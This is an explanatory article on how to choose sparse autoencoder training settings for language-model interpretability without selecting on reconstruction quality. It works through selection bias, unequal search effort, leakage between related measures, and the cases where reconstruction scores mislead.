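# Choosing sparse autoencoder training settings without looking at reconstruction quality

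## What is being chosen, and the measures available for choosing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers that means little to a reader, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, use these directions to look for concepts inside a model, trace how its parts affect one another and steer its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the method grew out of sparse coding and dictionary learning, two fields with decades of work behind them.

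Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires choosing how strongly to enforce sparsity, what learning rate to use and when to stop. These settings are usually chosen by reconstruction quality, which is how closely the SAE's output matches its input activation. But some studies compare SAEs on reconstruction quality, and tuning on it can bias the comparison. These studies instead choose settings based on sparsity on held-out data, whether sparsity and thresholds have stabilized late in training, and how many of the SAE's units never fire.

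### From activation to code and back

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. The SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a code $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of the code belongs to one unit, called a latent. Latent $i$ has a direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and its entry in the code is the coefficient of $d_i$ in the sum. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. $M$ is normally much larger than $n$, because researchers suspect that models represent more features (the things a latent should capture) than their activations have dimensions.

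Suppose $n = 2$ and $M = 3$, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. For $x = (2, 0.3)$, the inputs to $\sigma$, or pre-activations, are 2, 0.3 and −0.96. If $\sigma$ is the ordinary ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the code is $(2, 0.3, 0)$, and the decoder returns $x$ exactly with two latents active. Deleting the entry 0.3 leaves one active latent, but the output becomes $(2, 0)$ and the squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Most of the choices below are about how often to accept this kind of error in return for fewer active latents.

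The training loss sets the terms of the exchange:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises codes that are not sparse, and the third is one that some designs need to keep latents in use.

### Four ways to make the code sparse

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) combines ReLU with an L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the code's entries. The penalty pushes small entries to zero but also shrinks the large ones. In the toy example, the code with the lowest total loss at $\lambda = 0.2$ is $(1.9, 0.2, 0)$. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it is $(1.7, 0, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.18, twice the error from deleting only the small entry. The network could also lower the L1 penalty without changing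 its output by halving every entry and doubling every direction, so Cunningham and colleagues held the directions at unit length. The loss does not include L0, the average number of active latents per token. L0 results from training, and its value for a given $\lambda$ is known only after the run.

The TopK method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removes the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, the toy code is $(2, 0, 0)$, since TopK drops the small entry without shrinking the large one. L0 therefore equals $k$ for every token, in both training and use.

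Some tokens carry more information than others, so using the same number of latents for every token is restrictive. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the $B \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ tokens, regardless of how many come from each token. Some tokens in their experiments used a single latent and others more than 80. The average within a training batch is $k$ by construction, which leaves no penalty coefficient to tune, as with the $k = 64$ autoencoder for a drug-discovery model in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025). After training, a token's code should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to one global threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest kept entry in each batch over many batches. L0 then depends on the text and can differ from $k$.

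JumpReLU gives every latent a threshold $\theta_i$ of its own. A pre-activation above the threshold passes unchanged and one below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train these thresholds with a penalty on the number of active latents itself, $\lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$, which avoids the shrinkage of L1. The difficulty is that moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for almost any single token, so the loss has no usable gradient. Averaged over all tokens it does have one:

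$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $I_i$ is the squared error that switching off an activation at the threshold would add (0.09 in the toy example). Training raises the threshold when $I_i$ is below $\lambda$ and lowers it when $I_i$ is above $\lambda$, so the threshold settles where the two are equal. L0 again results from training.

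Reaching a particular L0 therefore takes a lot of compute. Bussmann and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations took the JumpReLU SAEs closest to the desired sparsity and so compared SAEs whose L0 differed considerably. Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a different penalty, $\lambda(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 / L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, and their SAEs ended with L0 close to the target. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark on synthetic data with known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use a controller that raises $\lambda$ during training while L0 is too high and lowers it while L0 is too low. Unlike TopK, neither method guarantees the target L0.

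### The settings left open

A setting, in what follows, is one complete combination of training options. Published recipes for JumpReLU show how far apart these can lie.

| Option | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | sweep over $\lambda$, with a warm-up over 10,000 steps | start at 1.0, then a controller with a target L0 |
| Learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
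| Learning-rate schedule | warm-up over the first 1,000 steps | linear decay to zero over the final third |
| Initial threshold | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Training length | 8 billion tokens | 200 million synthetic samples |

Differences in activation scale may explain part of the thousandfold gap in thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescale activations to a mean squared length of one, while the synthetic activations have an average length of 28. The gap is also partly due to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changing some options to suit their data.

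The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is the width of the window around the threshold within which pre-activations contribute to the estimate of the threshold gradient. If the window is too narrow, the estimate is noisy because few pre-activations fall inside it. Widening the window reduces this noise but biases the estimate by including pre-activations that are not really borderline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that a value of 0.001 worked across the models and layers they tried, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept it for the Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

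The initial threshold can determine whether a run succeeds. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also trains thresholds, examined a collapse at one site in a 3-billion-parameter model. The collapse began within a few steps of the thresholds becoming free to move. In pilot runs without a protective reset, 8 of the 16 that started from a threshold of 0.001 became unstable, as did all 8 that started from 1.0. These counts come from a single site and a variant architecture, so they do not carry over to JumpReLU in general.

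The appropriate learning rate and training length depend on the dictionary size, $M$. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, and that the number of tokens needed to converge grows roughly as $M^{0.6}$ on the small model GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues trained on 5 to 50 million activations, while Bussmann and colleagues used a billion.

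Finally, the auxiliary loss is meant to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing. In the version Gao and colleagues introduced, the strongest few hundred dead latents are used to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave behind, which gives them a gradient they would otherwise lack. Its settings are the weight $\alpha$, the number of dead latents that take part, and how long a latent must go without firing before it counts as dead. Bussmann and colleagues give 1/32 and 512 as the usual values for the first two. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) keeps the weight of 1/32 but uses 256 latents, and counts a latent as dead after 10 million activations without selection.

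Three candidate values for each of the six options in the table give 729 possible settings. A study has to choose one of these settings for each arm, meaning each method or condition it compares. It needs a selection rule, a stated procedure for making that choice based on some measurement.

### Measures of the result and measures of the run

Sparsity has a simple measure, $L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$, where the average runs over tokens. For reconstruction the standard choice is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

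$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one is no better than always answering with the mean. If the squared distance from the mean averages 4.5 and the squared error averages 0.09, FVU is 0.02. Many papers call the same quantity normalised mean squared error.

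Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define explained variance as $1 - \text{FVU}$. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the mean squared error in FVU with the variance of the error, computed for each coordinate. If an SAE's output is off by the same constant vector on every token, that error lowers explained variance under the first definition but not the second. Two papers can therefore report different explained variances for the same SAE.

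FVU treats all errors of equal size alike, whether or not the language model makes use of the part that went missing. Spliced loss tests this directly. One runs the language model, replaces $x$ by $\hat{x}$ at the chosen layer, lets the model finish, and records its average loss in predicting the next token:

$$\ell_{\text{spliced}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(\text{next token} \mid x \leftarrow \hat{x})\big]$$

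Papers often report the increase in loss over the untouched model, $\ell_{\text{spliced}} - \ell_{\text{clean}}$, as delta LM loss. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer of a 70-million-parameter model in this way, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47.

Loss recovered puts this on a scale between the untouched model and one whose activation is wiped to zero:

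$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{spliced}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{clean}}}$$

Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to this baseline, yet with the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

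These scores do not always move together. When He et al. doubled the target L0 from 80 to 160, explained variance changed little, while spliced loss generally improved. All of the scores still measure reconstruction quality, because each depends on how $\hat{x}$ differs from $x$, directly or through the model's predictions.

Other measures describe the training run. Held-out L0 is L0 on tokens outside the training data, with the SAE run as it will be in use. Late-window drift is how much held-out L0 or the thresholds still change near the end of training. The dead fraction is the share of latents that never fire on a stated number of tokens. We can compute all three from codes and thresholds without comparing $\hat{x}$ with $x$. They are still related to reconstruction, since a higher L0 usually gives a lower FVU.

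### How researchers usually choose

Researchers usually plot the two kinds of measure together. They train a series of SAEs that differ only in the penalty coefficient, or in $k$, and plot each one by its L0 and its FVU or spliced loss. For an L1 penalty, the steps can be coarse. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists four values from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-1}$, each ten times the last. The points form a curve, and by this standard a method is better if its curve lies closer to perfect reconstruction at every L0. Comparing curves works for ranking methods, but most later work needs a single SAE, so researchers have to choose one point on the curve.

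The trade-off curve gives little help in choosing a setting. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a natural stopping place as they varied their penalty, but found a smooth trade-off with no "bump" or "knee". They took this as some evidence that no single correct sparse decomposition exists, and added that confirming it would take many more experiments. A later result on a quite different network also shows no obvious stopping place. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), reconstruction error falls approximately as a power law in $k$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so no point stands out from its neighbours.

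So the choice falls to judgement, and reconstruction usually plays a part in it. *Mind the Tail* (2026) settled on TopK with $k = 32$ because it balanced sparsity, reconstruction and effect on the model's predictions. That is reasonable when the SAE is a tool for some other purpose. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) is more careful. It picks the penalty coefficient with the highest monosemanticity score (how far each latent responds to one kind of thing), provided that reconstruction is no worse than without the penalty. It then uses the same validation data to score class purity, which relies on human labels. The paper argues that the label-based scores remain independent of the choice because neither selection measure uses labels. This probably overstates their independence, since a latent that responds to one kind of thing will tend to be pure by class as well. Even if the argument holds,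 it doesn't cover reconstruction, which was used in the selection. Which measures can a study use to choose the setting when reconstruction is what it compares?

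## How choosing by the outcome biases a comparison

The simplest way to choose by reconstruction quality would be to train each arm at several settings, keep each arm's run with the lowest FVU, and compare those runs. This is selecting on the outcome, because the study picks settings by the same measure it uses to compare the arms. Every FVU depends partly on luck, so keeping the lowest favours lucky runs, and an arm with more runs has more chances of a lucky one.

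### The best of many noisy scores

Write the measured FVU of setting $j$ as

$$Y_j = q_j + \epsilon_j$$

where $q_j$ is the value the setting would average over many training runs and a great deal of evaluation data, and $\epsilon_j$ is noise. Some of the noise comes from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random initial weights and data order. Some comes from the particular tokens used for evaluation. If every setting faces the same tokens, an unusually hard sample raises all the scores together and favours none of them, so only the noise that differs between settings can affect the choice.

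Suppose that $n$ settings all have the same true value $q$, and that their noise is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest measured FVU then has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j Y_j\big] = q - c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. It is 0 for one setting, 0.85 for three and 1.87 for 20. For the 729 settings counted earlier it would be about 3.1.

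Suppose two arms, A and B, both have a true FVU of 0.2000 at every setting, with seed noise of 0.001. A study tries 20 settings for A and three for B. On average, A's best score is 0.1981 and B's is 0.1992, so A appears better by about 0.001 although the arms are identical. Each of the 23 runs is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the probability that the lowest comes from A is 20/23, or 87%.

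Noise of this size is realistic. *Beyond the Hard Budget* trains SAEs on image embeddings from three vision models and reports the standard deviation of $R^2$ over three seeds for 54 combinations of model, dataset, method and sparsity. Since $R^2$ is $1 - \text{FVU}$, FVU has the same standard deviations. They are 0.001 or less in 47 cases and 0.002 to 0.005 in the other seven, which all come from the one vision model trained on class labels.

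A false gap of 0.001 would hardly matter between methods that differ by 0.05, but SAE researchers also interpret much smaller differences. In the same paper, the first of two proposed regularisers (extra penalties added to a TopK SAE) changes $R^2$ by 0.002 or less in 16 of 18 comparisons.

### When the settings really differ

The example assumes that all settings are equally good, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that the true FVUs in each arm follow a normal distribution around 0.200 with standard deviation $\tau$. A search now finds better settings as well as luckier runs. The expected improvement in the measured score splits into two parts:

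$$c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \;=\; c_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} \;+\; c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The $\tau^2$ term is real improvement and the $\sigma^2$ term is luck. With $\tau = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the best score among A's 20 settings is on average 0.0052 higher than the best among B's three. Only 0.0002 of this is luck, and the other 0.0050 is a true difference between the two chosen settings. That difference is still misleading as a comparison of the arms, because B would have done as well with 17 more attempts.

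Training options can easily matter this much. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies SAEs trained near a network's readout, the final linear map that turns hidden activations into output scores. Its arms give the SAE the same information in different coordinates. One arm uses the output scores, and another, called RC-DS, removes the unequal scaling that the readout applies to different directions.

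One check varied only whether the encoder learned its own weights or copied them from the decoder after every update. With independent weights, explained variance on the training data rose from 0.9894 to 0.9937 for output scores and from 0.9865 to 0.9935 for RC-DS, and the gap between the two arms fell from 0.0029 to 0.0002. If only one arm had been given independent weights, most of the reported difference would have come from the training recipe.

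### Three problems and their cures

A study can remove captured noise, the luck that enters a score when the minimum is picked, by retraining the chosen setting on new seeds and reporting only the new runs. In the example with equal settings, this returns the expected FVU to 0.2000 in both arms. The study still needs enough new runs. With five seeds per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.0006, so a true gap of 0.001 would be hard to establish.

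Trying the same number of settings in each arm doesn't always remove the bias from choosing the best result. If one arm is noisier, its best run will tend to beat its own average by more. Suppose the standard deviation across seeds is 0.003 in A and 0.001 in B. If each arm tries 20 equally good settings, A gets a false lead of 0.0037 on average.

Unequal search effort needs a different cure. Retraining A's chosen setting would remove the 0.0002 of luck in the second example and leave the 0.0050 that came from searching harder. The study can give both arms the same budget, or it can report results as a function of budget. For the latter, it sorts an arm's $N$ scores from best to worst, $Y_{(1)} \le \dots \le Y_{(N)}$, and calculates the average best score among $n$ runs drawn at random from them:

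$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-n+1} \frac{\binom{N-i}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; Y_{(i)}$$

Suppose one arm has four runs, with FVUs of 0.197, 0.199, 0.201 and 0.203, and the other has only two. The four runs form six pairs. The lower FVU is 0.197 in three pairs, 0.199 in two and 0.201 in one, for an average of 0.1983. The fair comparison is between this average and the lower FVU of the other arm's two runs, and it requires no further training.

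Giving each method the same number of runs equalises tuning effort only roughly. Xiao and Wilson warn that equal search budgets do not guarantee equally well-optimised models. In several of their arms, the selected learning rate was the largest they tried, so a larger one may work better. A fixed grid can include good settings for one method and miss them for another.

A researcher who can decide when to stop trying settings can bias a comparison even when the reported budgets are equal. Suppose a researcher who expects A to win tries three equally good settings in each arm. If A is behind, the researcher tries three more for A, and stops as soon as it is ahead. Without the extra attempts, A would lead half the time. Allowing one extra round raises that probability to 6/9, and allowing two raises it to 9/12. If the paper leaves out the abandoned runs, readers cannot correct for them. Researchers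 can prevent this bias by fixing the candidates, the selection measure and the stopping point before seeing any results, as some SAE studies now do.

Researchers can also choose which results to emphasise. In Xiao and Wilson's largest study, the primary outcome was how well single latents detected labels such as the topic of a news story. They disclose that reconstruction was a secondary analysis and that they chose to emphasise it after examining the results. A fixed rule for the learning rate does not prevent this kind of choice.

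### Why held-out data is not enough

Evaluating on held-out data removes any advantage a setting had only because it happened to suit the tokens used for selection, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a lucky seed. A lucky seed produces a network that really does reconstruct better, on new tokens too. In the first example, all the noise came from seeds, so evaluating A's winner and B's winner on fresh data would leave the false gap at 0.001.

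Whether this is an error depends on the claim. The held-out FVU of that particular SAE is the right number for someone who plans to use it. A claim about the method is about what another researcher would get by training with the same settings, and testing it requires new seeds.

Testing on held-out data also doesn't remove the advantage a method gets from a longer search, because a better setting is still better on new data. And it does little to prevent bias if the analyst checks that data after each round of tuning, because the data is then being used to choose the settings.

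### How SAE papers choose in practice

Published studies differ both in what they use to choose and in how close this is to what they compare.

| Study | Candidates | Basis of choice | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ | lowest reconstruction error | mainly the share of dead latents |
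| *Mind the Tail* | six SAEs of three designs | a balance of seven measures | ways of selecting training images |
| *Beyond the Hard Budget* | penalty coefficients | highest monosemanticity, with reconstruction no worse than the baseline | monosemanticity, class purity and reconstruction |
| Xiao and Wilson, full vocabulary | two learning rates | lowest error on training data | label detection, then reconstruction |
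| Xiao and Wilson, small label sets | three learning rates | highest explained variance on tuning seeds | explained variance on new seeds and prompts |

Choosing the learning rate by reconstruction error can still bias a comparison of dead latents, because the two measures are related. Dead latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the run with the lowest error will often have fewer of them than a typical run. The reported dead fractions therefore describe SAEs tuned for reconstruction. This bias is unlikely to account for a difference as large as the paper's main one, between almost no dead latents on one model and over 70% on another.

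*Mind the Tail* has the least explicit rule, because it doesn't state how it weights the measures it balances. BatchTopK with the same budget as the chosen TopK SAE has the same normalised error, 0.26, and far fewer dead latents, 191 against 472. TopK does better on a measure of how well the codes preserve which activations are close to one another, 0.69 against 0.52. That could be a good reason to prefer TopK, since the method later looks for images with similar codes, but the paper doesn't give this reason. The choice matters little here, but in a study comparing TopK with BatchTopK, the result would depend on the unstated weights.

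In their full-vocabulary study, Xiao and Wilson chose training settings without using labels or any scoring results. This keeps the choice separate from the label-detection results, but less so from the reconstruction results, because error on the training texts strongly predicts error on new ones. They also chose each arm's learning rate by the error in that arm's own coordinates, which favored each arm when reconstruction was measured in those coordinates. RC-DS reconstructed the unscaled activations better than output-score SAEs in all 18 combinations of model, task and sparsity, while output-score SAEs reconstructed the output scores better in 17. Most of this pattern probably comes from the training losses, which differ in the same way. Selection could add little to it because there were only two learning rates to choose from.

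### Does leaving out the labels prevent leakage?

*Beyond the Hard Budget* denies that scoring class purity on its selection images is leakage, because the selection used no labels. But two measures can be related without sharing an input. Suppose the study picks the most monosemantic of $n$ equally good settings, and that the noise in monosemanticity has correlation $\rho$ with the noise in class purity. The choice then raises the expected purity by

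$$\rho\, c_n\, \sigma_P$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of the noise in purity. The bias is zero only if the correlation is zero.

The definitions of the monosemanticity score and class purity suggest that the two are positively correlated. The monosemanticity score takes pairs of images that activate a latent and averages the similarity of their embeddings, giving more weight to strong activations. Class purity is the share of activating images that belong to the latent's most common class. If a seed happens to produce a latent that fires only on owls, both scores go up. Labels can also affect the monosemanticity score indirectly, because the paper measures similarity in the embedding space of the same vision model it trains the SAE on. One of the three models was trained on class labels, so its embeddings probably place images of the same class close together.

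The bias is small compared with the paper's main results. For the label-trained model with $k = 32$, the first regulariser raises purity weighted by activation strength from 0.417 to 0.553. The seed noise is 0.0022, so even with perfect correlation, a search over 20 coefficients would add only about 0.004. However, the second regulariser's gain in weighted purity on SigLIP2, one of the other vision models, is at most 0.004, which selection alone might produce.

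The paper also gives some evidence against a lucky choice. Both selection measures change smoothly with the coefficient in the configuration it plots, and monosemanticity improves over a wide range of values. The first regulariser also improves monosemanticity when SAEs trained on ImageNet encode images from Open Images, raising it from 0.261 to 0.360 for the label-trained model at $k = 32$. This makes luck in the validation images an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out luck in the seeds, because the networks are the same.

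A more serious weakness is that the search was unequal. Each regularised SAE uses the best coefficient found for its configuration, while the baseline has a coefficient of zero and was not searched. The chosen coefficients take seven different values for the first regulariser and 12 for the second, which suggests a fairly fine search. A fairer design would train the baseline the same number of times with different learning rates or training lengths, then apply the same selection rule. It would also measure purity on images that were not used to make the choice.

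The selection rule also undermines the claim that the regularisers do not worsen reconstruction, because it rejects any coefficient that raises validation error above the baseline's. The SAE approaches the baseline as the coefficient approaches zero, so some very small coefficient will nearly always pass. The experiment does show that monosemanticity can rise noticeably within this limit.

### Best-tuned and blind-tuned comparisons

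All of these problems have cures that let a study go on tuning by reconstruction, and sometimes it should. Someone choosing between two SAE methods, with time to tune either, wants to know which one reconstructs better at its best. Let $q_{A,j}$ be the true FVU of arm A at setting $j$. The best-tuned comparison is

$$\Delta_{\text{best}} = \min_j q_{A,j} - \min_j q_{B,j}$$

A blind-tuned comparison uses a selection rule $r$ that never looks at FVU:

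$$\Delta_{\text{blind}} = q_{A,\,r(A)} - q_{B,\,r(B)}$$

Best-tuned and blind-tuned comparisons can favour different methods. Suppose method A has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU, where lower is better) of 0.18 at one setting and 0.24 at all the others, while method B has 0.19 at every setting. The best-tuned comparison favours A by 0.01. If the blind rule picks any other setting for A, the blind-tuned comparison favours B by 0.05. Both results are correct, but they describe different ways of using the methods.

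Xiao and Wilson's study with small label sets, in which the task was to label a text with one of six emotions, is a good example of the best-tuned design. The study chose each arm's learning rate from the same three options at each sparsity level, using two tuning seeds. The final comparison used five new seeds and 360 new prompts, under a protocol fixed before training. With four active latents, RC-DS led by 0.00058 in explained variance, with an interval from −0.00011 to 0.00128. On a second model, which reused the chosen learning rates without further search, the lead was 0.00008 and the interval again included zero. The study selected on the outcome but didn't report the selected scores as its results, and it found no clear winner.

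Without good tuning, a comparison can mostly measure how fast each arm trains. In an earlier experiment on the same task, RC-DS led output scores by 0.0198 after 60 passes through the training data but by only 0.0016 after 1,000. SAEs trained on ordinary hidden activations fell from first of four arms to last. Their explained variance rose from 0.7735 to 0.8025, while the other arms all passed 0.96. However, the hidden-activation SAEs were much larger and also had to reconstruct directions that don't affect the output. A blind rule that chose 60 passes would have ranked them first.

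Checking that training has settled may not prevent such a mistake. In Xiao and Wilson's check of training recipes, copied encoder weights with a decaying learning rate gave a stable loss in 10 of 12 runs, but only three met the accuracy requirement. They note that a small learning rate can keep the loss almost constant even when the fit is poor. This is a strong objection to blind selection, because a rule may choose SAEs that are stable but badly trained, and may do so more often in one arm of the comparison than in the other.

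The case for choosing settings without looking at FVU is stronger when the study compares conditions, such as activations from two layers or two versions of a model, because the SAE is then more like a measuring instrument. If the study tunes the SAE on FVU separately in each condition, any difference in tuning effort becomes part of the measured difference. The SAE with the lowest FVU also may not have the best dictionary, in which case its best-tuned FVU is less interesting.

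Choosing settings by a rule unrelated to FVU removes the advantage of a longer search. In the example with unequal settings, such a rule gives an expected true FVU of 0.2000 in both arms, whether it chooses among 20 settings or three. Tuning on FVU gives 0.1908 for A and 0.1959 for B. Blind selection therefore makes the comparison even, but reconstruction is worse in both arms.

In practice, a rule that uses L0 is rarely completely unrelated to FVU. The leakage formula for class purity applies here, with FVU in place of purity. If a rule kept the setting with the most extreme value of a diagnostic, and the noise in that diagnostic had a 0.3 correlation with the noise in FVU, the false gap in the first example would be 0.0003 instead of 0.001.

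## What reconstruction scores reveal and hide about a dictionary

Researchers mostly train SAEs to find the features a model uses. Even with no noise and equal search effort, choosing settings by FVU may not select the dictionary that matches those features best. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the clearest evidence comes from synthetic data, where researchers create the features and can check whether an SAE finds them.

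### When mixed latents reconstruct better than correct ones

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an incorrect dictionary reconstructs better than the correct one when L0 is lower than the number of features present. The SAE then has too few active latents to give each feature its own, and it can lower its error by combining several features in one direction.

An example with two features shows this. Their directions are $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0, 1)$, and each has strength 1 when present. The SAE may use only one latent per token. It uses the latent whose direction best fits the activation and outputs the activation's projection onto that direction. The correct dictionary has latents along $f_1$ and $f_2$. The mixed dictionary keeps $f_2$ but replaces $f_1$ with $(0.8, 0.6)$.

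| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| $f_2$ only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| average | | 0.40 | 0.088 |

When both features are present, the activation is $(1, 1)$. The correct dictionary can reconstruct only one of them, so its squared error is 1. The mixed latent returns $(1.12, 0.84)$, which is much closer. But on tokens with $f_1$ alone, it returns $(0.64, 0.48)$, as if $f_2$ were present at about half strength. The average error still falls by more than three quarters, even though the first latent no longer represents a single feature.

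Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for any number of features. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, so that its direction becomes $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to unit length. On tokens where latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present without an active latent of its own, the squared error in these two directions is

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon\, m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

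where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. For small $\varepsilon$ this falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the error on all other tokens grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error. The only condition is that some tokens contain more features than the SAE has active latents. With TopK, this can happen even when $k$ equals the true average, because some tokens have more features than average.

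The proof assumes an SAE with no biases and with the same weights in the encoder and decoder. To test ordinary SAEs, the authors built a small model with five features, with an average of two present at a time. They started a BatchTopK SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four took on a positive component of its direction. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component, and when there was no correlation, the latents didn't mix.

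The proof doesn't explain this dependence on the sign of the correlation. It predicts a positive tilt in every case, because feature strengths are positive. The trained SAEs probably behave differently because they have a decoder bias. The bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, so the latents absorb only the part that varies with their own activity.

In a larger model with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had the wrong directions. On the usual plot of L0 against reconstruction error, the correct dictionary would look worse than the incorrect one.

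Choosing the setting with the lowest FVU can mislead when the candidates have similar L0s that are all too low, because that setting may be the one that mixes features most effectively. If L0 differs between settings, the lowest FVU will usually come with the highest L0. A higher L0 is safer in this toy model, but only up to a point, since at an L0 of 18 the SAE mixed features again, though many of its latents remained correct.

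The features in these experiments are straight directions that add together, and features in real models may not be so simple. The evidence from language models is also indirect, since nobody can build the correct dictionary for comparison. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, SAEs with a very low L0 did worse at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can predict a label such as a text's topic. A proxy for the right L0 also suggested that these values were too low.

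### When one direction hides the error in the others

FVU can also look excellent because most of the variance is easy to reconstruct. Language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single dominant direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they examined.

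Let $v$ be a unit vector along the dominant direction, $w$ its share of the variance, and $V$ the total variance. The reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ has one part along $v$ and another part, $e_\perp$, at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, $\lVert e\rVert^2 = (v \cdot e)^2 + \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2$. The variance along $v$ is $wV$ and the variance elsewhere is $(1-w)V$, so

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}(v \cdot e)^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_\perp\rVert^2}{V} = w\,\text{FVU}_v + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

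Errors along the dominant direction are so costly that SAEs learn to reconstruct it almost perfectly. With $\text{FVU}_v$ close to zero,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the models where Delisle and Tan checked it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, so the reported score understates the error in that part by a factor of about 890. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would explain about 99.89% of the total.

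If every setting reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, dividing by $1-w$ changes the scale of the scores but not their order. If some settings reconstruct it less well, ranking them by total FVU can give the wrong order. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an FVU of 0.0001 along the dominant direction adds as much to the total as an FVU of 0.089 across all other directions.

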